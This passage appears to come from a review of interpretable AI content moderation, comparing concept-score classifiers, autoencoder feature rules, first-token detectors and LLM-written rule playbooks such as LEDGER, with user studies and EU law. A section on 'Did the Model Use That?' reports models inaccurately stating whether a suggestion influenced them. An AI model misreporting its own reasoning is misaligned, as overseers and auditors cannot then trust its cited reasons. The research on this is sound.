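A linear model can then combine the scores. For the cooking forum, suppose the weights are +3.0 for "insulting", +1.0 for "mocking" and −1.5 for "friendly", with a constant of −2.0. "You clown, this recipe needs salt" might score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 on the three adjectives. The total is 2.4 + 0.6 − 0.45 − 2.0 = 0.55, which is above zero, so the forum removes the comment. If the language model's input also showed that the two members had been joking all afternoon, the "friendly" score might rise to 0.7. The total would then be −0.05, and the comment would stay up.

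The paper's own classifier is more complex. It first adjusts the importance of each adjective according to all the others and then uses a small neural network, with about 76,000 weights in total. Nobody could work through it by hand, though the paper calls it fully transparent. The paper also tests logistic regression, a linear model, on the same adjective scores. The table gives macro-F1.

| Classifier | GermEval | ELF22 | HS-CS | CONAN | TSNH | Average |
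|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, conventional text features | 0.586 | 0.556 | 0.413 | 0.322 | 0.693 | 0.514 |
| Linear model, adjective scores | 0.777 | 0.671 | 0.577 | 0.602 | 0.723 | 0.670 |
| Small neural network, adjective scores | 0.781 | 0.693 | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.739 | 0.685 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large, trained on each dataset | 0.786 | 0.680 | 0.572 | 0.746 | 0.781 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o, with five examples | 0.854 | 0.651 | 0.390 | 0.763 | 0.642 | 0.660 |
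| Llama 3.1, asked for the label directly | 0.700 | 0.510 | 0.270 | 0.203 | 0.438 | 0.424 |

The readable model scores only 1.5 points below the small neural network on average, and about four below XLM-RoBERTa, a black-box network with roughly 560 million weights. It scores far above Llama 3.1's direct answers, although Llama 3.1 supplied all its inputs. Much of that lead probably comes from training on labelled examples, since Llama 3.1 answered without any examples of what the annotators meant by each label.

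Only part of this evidence concerns moderation. GermEval labels German posts as offensive or not, and HS-CS labels Reddit replies as hate, counter-speech or neutral. ELF22 distinguishes kinds of replies to trolls, TSNH separates counter-speech from other comments, and CONAN sorts counter-speech by strategy, such as facts or humour. GPT-4o led by almost eight points on GermEval, the dataset closest to a platform's task, though the team suspects the model had seen the dataset in training.

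The method is also slow, because the language model needs one query per adjective. Accuracy stopped improving at around 100 adjectives, so even a reduced list would require about 100 queries for each comment, while Llama Guard needs one. The system can reuse some of the computation between queries, but a platform would still need a lot of it to make the last step readable.

### What a concept score can carry

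A concept bottleneck is attractive because its verdict depends only on named concepts. That guarantee holds only if each score measures the concept it is named after, and the paper's examples show that some scores do not.

In one decision from HS-CS, a Reddit user says they enjoyed a film about the band Queen because they did not know the band well enough to notice the inaccuracies. The system classified this as counter-speech, as the dataset does, although nothing in the exchange is hateful. The ten adjectives most relevant to the decision included "moderating", "conciliatory", "amused" and "admiring", which make sense for a friendly disagreement, but also "exclusionary", which does not. "Exclusionary" is among the top ten in all three of the paper's example decisions, one from each class, so its score probably did not reflect a judgment about exclusion.

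In the hate speech example, a user insults someone with a slur about disability. The top adjectives include "abusive" and "hurtful", but also "sexist" and "gender discriminatory". The last two describe the previous comment, written by someone else, which the prompt included only as context. The language model confused the two comments. A moderator who read only the adjectives might wrongly tell the user that they had been sexist.

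Scores can also leak information in a less visible way. Llama 3.1 might give slightly higher scores for "rough" to comments in a particular dialect. If such comments were more often labelled as hate in the training data, the linear model would learn to use the difference, but its weight on "rough" would still look sensible to the moderator.

Two experiments suggest that the names matter less than they seem to. In the first, GPT-4o proposed 321 adjectives, which covered only 24% of the experts' list, even counting synonyms as matches. A system with GPT-4o's list scored 0.778 on GermEval and 0.720 on TSNH, compared with 0.781 and 0.739 for the experts' list. In the second, the team shuffled the scores of one adjective at a time among the comments. This rarely made any difference, though shuffling "insulting" lowered the GermEval score by 3.7 points.

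One explanation is that the lists are full of near-synonyms, so "derogatory" can replace "degrading". Another is that most scores reflect the same general impression of the text. A good test would be to replace the adjectives with irrelevant ones, such as "metallic" or "triangular", and measure how much accuracy remains. Under either explanation, a moderator who sets a suspicious adjective's weight to zero may not fix the problem, because other adjectives can supply the same information once the model is retrained.

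The scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. Telling the language model that it was a linguist or a sociologist barely changed them, but adding a definition of each adjective changed them so much that the correlation between old and new scores was only about 0.6. This suggests that the model's interpretation of a word like "insulting" is not fixed.

Fifteen of the team's colleagues rated the adjectives behind a set of decisions, and judged 42% relevant, 30% perhaps relevant and 28% irrelevant. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations look to readers, but they can't show whether a plausible adjective was actually measuring something else.

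### Rules over a network's internal features

Asking a language model about named concepts requires someone to choose the concepts. Researchers can instead look for useful signals in the model's internal state, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites the internal state at each token as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero. To find out what a feature means, researchers read the texts on which it is most active.

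Aswal and Hudelot (2025) built logical rules from such features in *LLMSymGuard*, a system also called ConceptGuard. They trained an autoencoder on the first layer of a small Llama model while it processed 1,500 harmful prompts. Only 473 of the 8,192 features were active to any extent. Most of those responded to punctuation or stock phrases, and GPT-4.1 helped pick out 134 that responded to meaningful words. The best rule blocks a prompt if at least eight of these features are unusually active on the same token.

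| Rule or moderator | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the 134 features | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least eight features on one token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 39.2% | 0.0% |

The rule caught twice as many harmful prompts as Llama Guard 3 1B, the small model that had scored zero in Majhi and colleagues' tests, but it blocked 21.6% of the harmless prompts. If 1% of prompts were harmful, fewer than 4% of the rule's flags would be correct. Llama Guard blocked none of the 250 harmless prompts, which is consistent with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 1.2%. Even at that rate, about a quarter of its flags would be correct. Aswal and Hudelot did not test how many harmful prompts Llama Guard would catch if its threshold were lowered until it also blocked 21.6% of harmless prompts. They also seem to have chosen the rule's settings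 using the test prompts, which would inflate its results.

A person can list the features that triggered a block and the token on which they were active. The features' names are the weak point, because all 134 features responded strongly to several categories of harm, and 131 responded to "illegal and dangerous activities". Naming that category for nearly every feature explains little. The team selected the features without using any harmless prompts, so they could easily have included a feature for ordinary words that often occur in harmful requests. That would account for the result in the table's first row.

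*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a detector that avoids this mistake by comparing toxic and clean texts. For each feature, the team subtracted the share of clean texts on which it was active from the share of toxic texts on which it was active. They kept the one to ten features with the largest difference and flagged a text if any of them was active anywhere in it. The detector has no weights to learn. On a test set of 1,000 English texts, half of them toxic, its F1 was above 0.90 at the best layer of the network. It kept 99% of its performance when the team chose the features using a tenth of the data.

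This rule is remarkably short for such a high score, and detecting toxic text is closer to a forum's task than detecting jailbreaks. Gao and colleagues similarly found that 16 internal signals reproduced a toxicity classifier far better than 16 words did. But an F1 of 0.90 on balanced data typically means that about 10% of clean texts are flagged. If 1% of texts were toxic, only about 8% of flags would then be correct. The team did not compare the detector with a language-model moderator or a list of swear words, so it is unknown whether the features work better than either.

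Features that the team had found in English also worked well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. This shows that the features respond to more than particular English words. But because the rule is the same in every language, readers can't tell from the rule alone that it works badly in one of them.

*Qwen-Scope* selects features without requiring anyone to interpret them. A moderator can trace a flag to a token and a feature number. If the token is an ordinary word rather than an obvious insult, the moderator has to study many other texts that activate the feature before deciding whether the flag was a mistake. The team could have had a language model describe each feature, as it did for other purposes, but a description is a guess about what a feature has in common across texts and can leave out the cases that cause errors.

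### The first token of a reply

A linear model can also use the probabilities an AI assistant assigns to the first word of its reply. Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, so such a request tends to raise the probability of a first word like "Sorry", even when the assistant then complies. Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) used this observation to build a detector called MULI, described in *Toxicity Detection for Free*.

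MULI reads the probability $p_t$ that the assistant gives to every token t in its vocabulary as the first token of a reply, before the assistant writes anything. It then calculates

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_t w_t \cdot \text{norm}\left(\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\right)$$

where "norm" puts all tokens on a common scale. The logarithm matters because it makes small probabilities count. If "Sorry" has a probability of 1% after one prompt and 0.01% after another, the assistant will almost certainly not begin with "Sorry" in either case, but the logarithms are −4.6 and −9.2. Training penalises non-zero weights, so most of the tens of thousands of tokens end up with almost no influence.

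The team used Llama 2 with seven billion weights as the assistant and tested MULI on real chatbot prompts from ToxicChat and the larger LMSYS-Chat-1M collection. The table gives recall at two false-positive rates. Unlike the moderators it was compared with, MULI was trained on other prompts from the same collection.

| Recall in % | ToxicChat, 1% false positives | ToxicChat, 0.1% | LMSYS, 1% | LMSYS, 0.1% |
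|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULI | 81.2 | 42.5 | 88.7 | 66.9 |
| Llama Guard | 49.7 | 5.3 | 67.5 | 7.3 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 39.0 | 6.1 | 81.6 | 63.7 |
| Score for "Cannot" alone | 34.0 | 8.3 | 43.7 | 2.0 |

If 1% of prompts were toxic, about 81% of MULI's flags on ToxicChat would be correct at the stricter setting, compared with 35% of Llama Guard's. But the gap in the share of toxic prompts caught, 42.5% to 5.3%, could change if a few prompts were labeled differently. ToxicChat's test set has 4,721 harmless prompts, so a 0.1% limit on false alarms allows only four. The three prompts labeled harmless that MULI scored highest all ask for risqué material, which another annotator might have called toxic. At a 1% limit, where the result depends on about 47 prompts, MULI's lead is smaller but still large.

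Part of MULI's lead comes from being tested on data similar to its training data. On a third dataset, from OpenAI, its recall at a 1% false positive rate was 37% or 41%, depending on its training dataset, compared with 35% for Llama Guard. At a 0.1% false positive rate, MULI's recall was about 25% and Llama Guard's was 15%. However, MULI needs few labeled examples. After training on one toxic prompt and nine harmless ones, it caught 61% of ToxicChat's toxic prompts at a 1% false positive rate.

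Anyone can list MULI's weights and recalculate a verdict from the token probabilities, but the weights are harder to interpret as reasons. Hu and colleagues ranked all tokens from the strongest sign of toxicity (0%) to the strongest sign of harmlessness (100%), and most tokens in between had weights close to zero.

| Token | Rank after training on ToxicChat | Rank after training on LMSYS |
|---|---|---|
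| "Sorry" | 80% | 2% |
| "Cannot" | 0.6% | 10% |
| "Unable" | 0.1% | 4% |
| "Sure" | 26% | 91% |

"Sorry" is one of the strongest signs of toxicity in one version and has almost no weight in the other, probably because "Sorry", "Cannot" and "Unable" become more probable together, so training can put the weight on any of them. Both versions may work well, but a moderator would be wrong to conclude from the ToxicChat weights that "Sorry" does not indicate toxicity.

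Suppressed refusals are also only part of what MULI detects. The team built a version on GPT-2, an old model that nobody had trained to refuse. At a 1% false positive rate, it still caught 41% of ToxicChat's toxic prompts, slightly more than OpenAI's moderation service. The probabilities of first tokens evidently carry general information about a prompt, including its topic and style, as well as any tendency to refuse, and the weights do not separate the two.

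MULI adds almost no computation for a company that already runs an assistant, because the assistant computes these probabilities anyway. A forum would have to run a language model on every post. It would also have to check whether the signal exists for forum posts, since a post that insults another member contains no request for an assistant to refuse. The team did not test forum posts or deliberate attacks on the detector.

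Changes to the assistant can also weaken MULI. When the team used a compressed version of Llama 2, of the kind companies run to save memory, recall at 0.1% fell from 44% to 18%, even with weights fitted to the compressed model. An auditor who inspected only the linear model could not foresee this drop.

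## Rule lists written by one language model and applied by another

Rules in ordinary prose are easier to interpret than MULI's weights but harder to apply. A moderator understands "Allow swearing that is only there for emphasis" immediately, but applying the rule to millions of posts takes a language model. In LEDGER, which Badhe and Tiwari published in November 2026, one language model writes such rules and a cheaper one applies them. The rules made the cheaper model more accurate on three test sets, two of which contain hateful and offensive posts from social media.

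### How LEDGER writes a playbook

The official policy stays in the prompt unchanged. In the main test, it has three short sections that define hate speech, offensive speech and normal speech. The evaluation model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, classifies every post. The optimiser model, Gemini 4 Argon, writes the playbook, a list of about ten clauses that comes after the policy in the prompt.

1. The evaluation model classifies 240 to 480 labelled posts using the policy alone, which separates its errors from its correct decisions.
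2. A program counts how often the model applied each section wrongly and how often it missed a violation. If false alarms dominate, most of the clauses will be exceptions. If misses dominate, most will describe violations.
3. The optimiser reads the errors and 120 of the correct decisions, then drafts three playbooks.
4. The evaluation model classifies the posts again with a playbook in its prompt, and cites the clauses it applied before it gives each verdict.
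5. The program compares the two runs and records what changed on the posts where the model cited each clause.
6. It locks the reliable clauses, deletes the useless ones and returns the rest to the optimiser for repair.

The last three steps repeat for up to three rounds. The program then scores each playbook by its macro-F1, minus penalties for unfairness to protected groups and for doing badly on any one class. It picks the playbook with the highest score, and the optimiser is not used after that.

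Each clause has a trigger, a verdict and a "do not apply when" condition. A clause for the cooking forum might read, "Allow a post that quotes an insult in order to complain about it. Do not apply when the writer adds an insult of their own." Within each section, the evaluation model must check exceptions before violations, and it uses the official policy if no clause applies.

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes a similar method that uses if-then rules with stated exceptions. The method instructs the model not to make changes that would overturn known correct cases. LEDGER reruns the evaluation model and counts the overturned cases.

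### Fixed errors and broken decisions

A playbook can correct the policy's errors, but it can also spoil decisions that were already right. The change in accuracy is

$$\frac{\text{errors fixed} - \text{correct decisions broken}}{\text{number of examples}}$$

Suppose the cooking forum has 400 labelled posts, and the clause about quoted insults fixes 18 errors and breaks 5 correct decisions. Accuracy rises by (18 − 5)/400, or 3.25 percentage points. LEDGER would not lock the clause, because it requires at least 80% of the changed decisions to be fixes, and only 18 of the 23 are (78%). The optimiser would receive the five broken decisions and tighten the "do not apply when" condition. If the new version still fixed 18 errors but broke only 2 correct decisions, the gain would be 4 percentage points and 90% of the changes would be fixes.

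An optimiser that sees only the errors can easily write rules that break more decisions than they fix. Suppose the policy wrongly removes complaints that quote an insult. A rule that allows posts quoting another member would restore them, but it would also match "You wrote 'add salt', you clown", which the policy had correctly removed. Correct decisions usually outnumber errors, so breaking even a small share of them can outweigh the fixes. With 320 correct decisions and 80 errors, a rule that fixes a tenth of the errors gains 8 posts, while breaking 3% of the correct decisions loses about 10. A second rule against calling members clowns would match the same comment, and an unordered list doesn't determine which rule takes precedence.

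Badhe and Tiwari tested an unordered list of this kind, with no "do not apply when" conditions and no check against correct decisions. On HateXplain, it corrected 89 errors but introduced 96 new ones, so accuracy fell from 60.2% to 58.8%. The model labeled fewer posts as hate speech, and its F1 for that class dropped from 0.72 to 0.58. For the same reason, it mislabeled only 7% of the non-hateful posts about protected groups as hate speech, compared with 17% for LEDGER. A low false-positive rate is therefore weak evidence that a rule list is good unless recall also stays high.

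The flat list lacked three things, so this comparison cannot show that the order of the clauses matters. In another test, the optimiser rewrote the whole playbook each round and also saw correct decisions. This version fixed 68 errors and introduced 27 new ones. It got one fewer post right than LEDGER, and its macro-F1 was 0.671 against LEDGER's 0.684. Showing the optimiser correct decisions therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement over the flat list. LEDGER had a clearer lead on the second test set, at 0.737 against 0.706.

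### Results on posts and contracts

Social Bias Frames contains social-media posts labelled for offensiveness and implied stereotypes. The third test set, which is unrelated to moderation, consists of clauses from online terms of service. The model compares these clauses with EU rules on unfair contracts.

| | HateXplain | Social Bias Frames | Contract clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test texts | 500 | 350 | 350 |
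| Macro-F1, policy alone | 0.589 | 0.695 | 0.749 |
| Macro-F1, with playbook | 0.684 | 0.737 | 0.860 |
| Errors fixed | 79 | 49 | 46 |
| Correct decisions broken | 37 | 25 | 9 |
| False positives, policy alone | 40.9% | 7.4% | 19.1% |
| False positives, with playbook | 16.8% | 18.5% | 9.8% |

For the posts, the last two rows show how often the model labeled non-hateful posts that mention a protected group as hate speech. For the contracts, they show how often it wrongly put other clauses in the main category of unfair terms.

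On HateXplain, these false positives fell from 56 to 23 of 137 posts. They fell from nine to zero among the 29 posts about gay people, but only from nine to seven among the 11 posts about Jewish people. On Social Bias Frames, false positives rose from two to five of 27 posts. That sample is too small to show much, but LEDGER's settings allow an increase of up to ten points before any penalty applies. A version without this allowance had four false positives and a macro-F1 of 0.690, slightly below the policy alone. The published 0.737 is the best result of three finished versions on the test posts, so part of that gain may be luck.

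In the contract test, the playbook reduced false alarms, but the model also caught fewer unfair clauses. The published scores imply that the number of fair clauses flagged fell from 74 to 33 of 179, while the number of unfair clauses caught fell from 162 to 155 of 171. In the full collection, 10.7% of clauses are unfair. At that share, the proportion of flags that are correct would rise from about 22% to 37%, and perhaps higher, because the fair clauses in the test were chosen for containing suspicious terms.

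LEDGER scored 0.684 on HateXplain. This compares well with the 0.639 scored by the linear word-frequency model in Paschalides and colleagues' test, though the two tests used different samples. The linear model was trained on 5,000 posts, while LEDGER used 680, including those for choosing between playbooks. BERT models trained on about 15,000 posts score between 0.674 and 0.687. All of these classifiers' labels differ from the annotators' on a large share of posts, including nearly a third for LEDGER.

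The repair rounds did not always help. The HateXplain playbook in the table was already at its best after the first round. With half as many training posts, repairs raised macro-F1 from 0.605 to 0.654, and on the contracts from 0.838 to 0.860.

The playbooks also work with models that did not help write them. Badhe and Tiwari gave the HateXplain playbook unchanged to two other models, and macro-F1 rose by 6.6 points for Gemma 4 and 15.0 points for GLM-5.2. A playbook written by Claude Opus 5.5 improved all three evaluation models by 5.7 to 12.0 points. These gains must come from the text of the clauses, since the new models had nothing else to learn from.

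### A new rule for every post

LEDGER applies the same ten clauses to every post. In *CHAIRO*, Lu, Mou and Wu (2026) instead trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write a new rule for each post. The model writes the rule, a similar case and some reasoning before giving its verdict. They first looked up similar labelled posts to create training examples, then trained the model on these to reason by analogy. A larger model then derived a rule from each post and its analogies, and they trained the smaller model again with those rules included.

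CHAIRO's average F1 was 0.892 on a collection of moderation data covering politics, pornography, violence, gambling and bias. The same model trained on reasoning without rules scored 0.839, DeepSeek V3 scored 0.803 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.397. The last two were not trained on this collection's labels, and Llama Guard has no category for gambling, for example. On the Aegis safety data, CHAIRO scored 0.680 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.616. The explicit rules seem to contribute little to these results, since the average on the first collection was still 0.880 when the team skipped the second round of training, which adds the rules.

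Three people with moderation experience preferred CHAIRO's rules to rules derived from single posts in 85% of 100 cases. Another language model's score rose from 0.743 to 0.887 when it received CHAIRO's rules. But the rule in the paper's main example begins "This example indirectly constitutes discrimination", which states the verdict. The other model may have been copying CHAIRO's verdicts, which would explain why its score is so close to CHAIRO's own.

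Rules that exist for only one post are better understood as explanations, because nobody can read them before the model uses them and a platform cannot count how many errors each rule fixes.

### A whole policy from one sentence

*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Deep Policy Research, a system built with the advertising company Taboola. A platform that has neither a detailed policy nor labelled posts could use it to write a policy from only a short definition, such as one sentence on harassment. In each of three rounds, Llama 3.3 writes web searches to fill gaps in the draft, turns the results into rules, and removes irrelevant rules and duplicates. It then sorts the rules into titled sections, and a second model applies the finished policy.

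Compared with the definitions alone, the drafted policies raised average F1 on five categories of OpenAI's moderation test set from 0.752 to 0.792 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.810 to 0.831 for Qwen2.5. Policies from OpenAI's general research agent scored 0.776 with Llama 3.1 and 0.800 with Qwen2.5. Both models performed worse with six labelled examples in place of a policy than with the definitions alone.

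The team also tested the method on real adverts, which combine text with an image. They replaced one section of Taboola's expert-written policy at a time. The table shows F1 and the average score, from 0 to 2, that three senior reviewers gave the drafted rules for relevance to the company.

| Type of advert | No section | Drafted section | Expert section | Reviewers' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
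| Misleading | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Financial claims | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.69 |
| Exploitative | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Offensive | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.28 |

The reviewers gave their highest score to the rules on financial claims, which fell furthest short of the experts' section. They agreed with one another on those rules no more often than chance would predict. If senior reviewers cannot tell from reading a rule list how well it will work, a platform also has to test the list on labelled cases.

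Some flaws are easy to see. The experts ban images of well-known people who died in the last six months, but the closest drafted rule states only that exploitative adverts may exploit a dead celebrity's image, which is too vague to decide any particular case. Another rule, that sexual messages often contain fewer words like "I" and "my", comes from a newspaper article about the language of sex offenders, and a moderator could delete it in seconds.

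### Whether a model can follow the list

LEDGER relies on the evaluation model to check the clauses in the right order and to recognise when an exception applies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested these skills on conversations with AI assistants, using policies that language models had written. The tested models had to name exactly the rules each conversation broke. GPT-5.5 did so in 54.0% of cases when the policy had about 16 independent rules, in 35.3% when exceptions and extra conditions brought the total to about 29, and in 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts.

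The task is harder than LEDGER's, which needs only one verdict per post. A model that judged each of 29 rules correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right in only about 31% of cases. But the kind of mistake the models made is still relevant to LEDGER. When the policies had exceptions, most models made most of their errors on the exceptions, often because a phrase resembled the exception but the rest of the conversation ruled it out. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) reports a similar weakness for posts with text and images, where the best model had a macro-F1 of 0.648 at identifying how rules relate to one another.

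The clause record for HateXplain fits this pattern. On the training posts, exceptions account for 75 of the 80 fixes and 34 of the 37 broken decisions. The clauses that describe hate speech and offensive speech changed very few decisions, presumably because the model could already recognize both.

Judging one rule at a time can improve accuracy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard identified the exact set of rules in 2.0% of cases when it read a whole policy with exceptions, and in 42.3% when it judged each rule separately alongside the relevant context. A platform would have to pay for one call per rule, or about 29 per conversation.

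### What a cited clause proves

The clauses are readable, but many depend on judgments left to the evaluation model. One exception covers reclaimed terms in "benign in-group camaraderie", and one violation requires slurs "coupled with malice". A short post often does not reveal whether the writer belongs to the group or means any harm, so the model has to guess, and nobody can inspect how it does so.

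The same playbook also gives different results with different models. False positives on protected groups were 17% with Flash-Lite, 26% with GLM-5.2 and 34% with Gemma 4. An auditor who has read the whole playbook still needs to know which model applies it. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that rules in a prompt are just more instructions, which may conflict with others the model has received. A post could also contain instructions that conflict with the rules, and LEDGER's tests included no such posts.

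The evaluation model cited at least one clause for 99.6% of the HateXplain test posts. It names the clause before giving its verdict, so the clause could influence the verdict. But in 57% of the citations on the training posts, the model had reached the same, correct verdict without a playbook. The clause may describe those posts accurately, but it was not needed for the correct verdict. The clearest case is the clause against dehumanising language, which the model cited on 67 posts. The playbook did not change whether the verdict was correct on any of them.

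As with the Bluesky citations, the test is to delete the clause and run the model again. Zhou, Sang and colleagues used this kind of test in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) to check whether models know what influenced their answers. They gave models general-knowledge questions with a user's suggested answer. If a model gave the suggested answer, they removed the suggestion and asked the question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model repeated that answer at most once.

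The models also had to state whether they had relied on the suggestion. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where 0.50 is chance. Most models rarely reported being influenced, but GPT-5 mini reported relying on the suggestion in 71% of the cases where it had mattered and 65% of those where it had not. LEDGER's evaluation model, which cites a clause for almost every post, may also be citing clauses whether or not they influenced its decisions.

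A model might report more reliably on policy clauses than on user suggestions. Training can also improve these reports. Zhou and colleagues raised a small model's score from 0.49 to 0.86 by training it on the results of its own reruns, without human labels. But training only on user suggestions made its reports about other kinds of information worse, so a platform would have to include policy clauses in the training.

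Badhe and Tiwari report, without giving figures, that editing or deleting one of LEDGER's clauses mostly changes verdicts that cited it. This suggests that the citations are at least partly right.

The same model classified the same posts with and without the playbook, so the playbook as a whole caused the fixes and breaks counted in the record. The gain was similar on new posts, at 8.4 points on the test set and about 9 on the training posts. Only the division of credit among individual clauses depends on the model citing them correctly.

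Even so, the record helps a moderator decide what to work on. One exception downgrades harsh complaints about migrants and other groups from hate speech to offensive speech, provided that they do not dehumanise anyone. The model cited this exception on 63 posts and was right about only 30. With the policy alone, it was right about only 22 of those posts, so deleting the exception would probably lead to more mistakes. A moderator could instead read the 33 mistakes and rewrite the exception.

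Of the ten clauses in the HateXplain playbook, only one met the standard for locking. It allows swearing that is used for emphasis and attacks nobody. The clause fixed 19 errors and broke 3 correct decisions. Fixes made up 86% of those changes, but with only 22 changes, the true share could plausibly be from 67% to 95%. A platform with thousands of past decisions could narrow that range by classifying them with and without the clause.

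## What readable rules give users, moderators and regulators

LEDGER's clause records help the people who maintain a rule list. Readable rules might also help people who want their own filters, moderators who review flagged posts, users whose posts are removed, and regulators. Experiments have found some benefits, though smaller than advocates of transparency might hope.

### Personal filters in fifteen minutes

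In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people who could not program to build filters for YouTube comments. Most were undergraduates at two American universities. Each participant imagined running a channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral, and labelled 100 real comments "keep" or "remove", choosing to remove 35 on average. The researchers tested the filters against these labels, so they measured how well the filters matched personal taste rather than a written policy.

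The participants then had 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order. With the labelling tool, they marked more comments to train a program. With the rule tool, they wrote lists of phrases. A rule could remove comments that contained a phrase from each of two lists, unless they also contained one from a third. A language model suggested similar phrases, and the tool showed which phrases had triggered each removal. The language model only helped write the rules, and the resulting program matched keywords. With the prompt tool, participants described unwanted comments in plain English, and GPT-4 moderated comments using those descriptions.

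The table shows how many percentage points higher the prompts scored than the rules. Only the differences in recall and F1 are statistically significant.

| Prompts minus rules | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | +27.7 | +27.0 | +23.2 |
| Precision | +3.1 | −1.6 | −2.3 |
| F1 | +15.5 | +13.3 | +10.5 |
| Accuracy | +2.1 | +1.1 | +0.1 |

Accuracy was equal at the end, but the prompts led by 23 points in recall. With 35 unwanted comments in 100, that means they caught about eight more of them. For accuracy to stay the same, they must also have removed about eight more comments that the participant wanted to keep. About half of the extra removals were therefore mistakes, even though the team had chosen the comments so that nearly half were toxic. The share of mistakes would probably be higher on an ordinary feed, where few comments are unwanted.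 The GPT-4 version dates from 2023, and a current model would probably do better.

The labelling tool ended with about the same recall as the rules, but its precision was almost ten points lower.

Participants built a good filter fastest with prompts, which on average reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes and then levelled off. The rules' recall was still rising when time ran out, so a longer session might have narrowed the gap. Precision hardly improved with either tool, because participants found it easier to add another category of unwanted comment than to narrow an existing one.

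The easiest tool to start with depended on what people already knew about their preferences. Those who could recognise an unwanted comment but not define one preferred labelling, which participants also rated as the least demanding and least frustrating. Prompts suited people with clear, general wishes, such as seeing no threats, while rules suited those who wanted to avoid one subject, such as news of a particular bombing.

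Revising a filter was hard with every tool. With rules, participants could see why the filter had made a mistake. They could fix it if they had forgotten a synonym or a spelling, but not if the same word was hostile in one comment and harmless in the next. With prompts, they often could not explain the mistake. GPT-4 removed "Jessica is the best" from one participant's comments. Another participant pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, and GPT-4 still let that comment through. Several participants ended up writing prompts that looked like rules, with lists of insults.

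When participants ranked the tools for real use, they had no clear favorite, even though prompts had a higher F1. One person who thought prompts caught more still said, "I just like the transparency of rules more." But participants read an average of 127 comments while writing rules and only 53 while writing prompts, which is a drawback for someone who wants a filter to avoid reading abuse.

### Explanations for moderators and users

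Professional moderators know their policy well, so an explanation has less to offer them. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 Snapchat moderators, who each judged 2,400 posts. They saw a third of the posts as text only, a third with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with the relevant words highlighted and tagged by role, such as "target" or "dehumanising comparison".

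Moderators took about 18 seconds per post. Highlighting saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, and the policy rule saved no time. Accuracy did not change significantly in either case, even on posts with deliberately wrong explanations. Nine of the 25 moderators became clearly faster with highlighting and three became slower. All three had started with the highlighted posts, so they may still have been getting used to the material. In a survey afterwards, 21 preferred the highlighting. The saving would come to about 370 hours per million posts, enough to help a large platform but not a small forum.

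Human annotators made the highlights, because the best available model reached an F1 of only 53% on that task. A keyword program can highlight the words it matched without error, and it can also tag their roles if its author keeps targets and insults in separate lists. Llama Guard returns a category name, which is closer to the bare policy rule that moderators mostly consulted only when in doubt.

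Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) found in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* that an explanation can also make people worse at spotting an error. In their study, 450 people in Germany had to find the two illegal posts in a simulated feed of 12 and report each under the right provision of German law. A third had no help, a third saw one provision suggested by an AI system with a short reason, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions. Both groups with help got AI advice that was right on one illegal post and wrong on the other.

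| Correct provision chosen | AI right | AI wrong | Median time, AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 236 seconds |

At these rates, the single suggestion would produce more correct reports only if the AI system were right more than about 86% of the time. Even that may overstate the benefit of the single suggestion, because the difference in the first column could be due to chance. The most harmful errors were plausible ones, such as suggesting the provision on incitement to crime for a post that fell under the one on hate speech. Neither kind of help improved the explanations that participants had to write themselves, which raters scored about the same as those of people who had no help.

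These participants were reporting posts, not appealing removals, but an appeal involves a similar comparison between a post and a rule. A user who is given only one reason for a removal may not think of the exception that would allow the post. Notices from a keyword program have this weakness too. A platform could reduce it by printing the exceptions beside the rule, which is easy with a rule list because the exceptions are already written down.

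Explanations may also affect what users do next. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) followed 9.3 million Reddit users through 11.8 million moderation events between 2021 and 2025. Users who heard from a bot complied more and withdrew less than users who heard from a moderator's personal account or a shared team account. Longer explanations were associated with less resistance after routine violations but could backfire after serious ones. Earlier research summarised in *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) found that removal explanations guided behaviour equally well whether a human or a bot wrote them.

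The Reddit study is observational, and bots may handle different cases from those moderators handle. Its measure of compliance is also generous. A user counts as compliant if they keep posting and moderators seldom act against them again, so a user who has learned to evade a filter by writing "cl0wn" would also count.

### What European law requires

Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a hosting service to send people a statement of reasons when it removes or restricts what they posted. *Automated Transparency* (2024) lists the minimum contents: the restriction, any use of automated tools, the legal or contractual ground, why the content falls under that ground, and how to contest the decision. The service must also state the facts it relied on, and the statement must be clear and as specific as the circumstances reasonably allow. The duty does not cover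 deceptive commercial content sent in bulk, which includes much of the spam that word rules detect best.

Article 15 requires services to publish regular reports on their moderation. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) explains that these reports must include the error rate of the services' automated tools. Article 20 requires platforms to let users challenge a decision free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome of these complaints, so software alone cannot decide them. Small companies are exempt from Articles 15 and 20 but not from Article 17.

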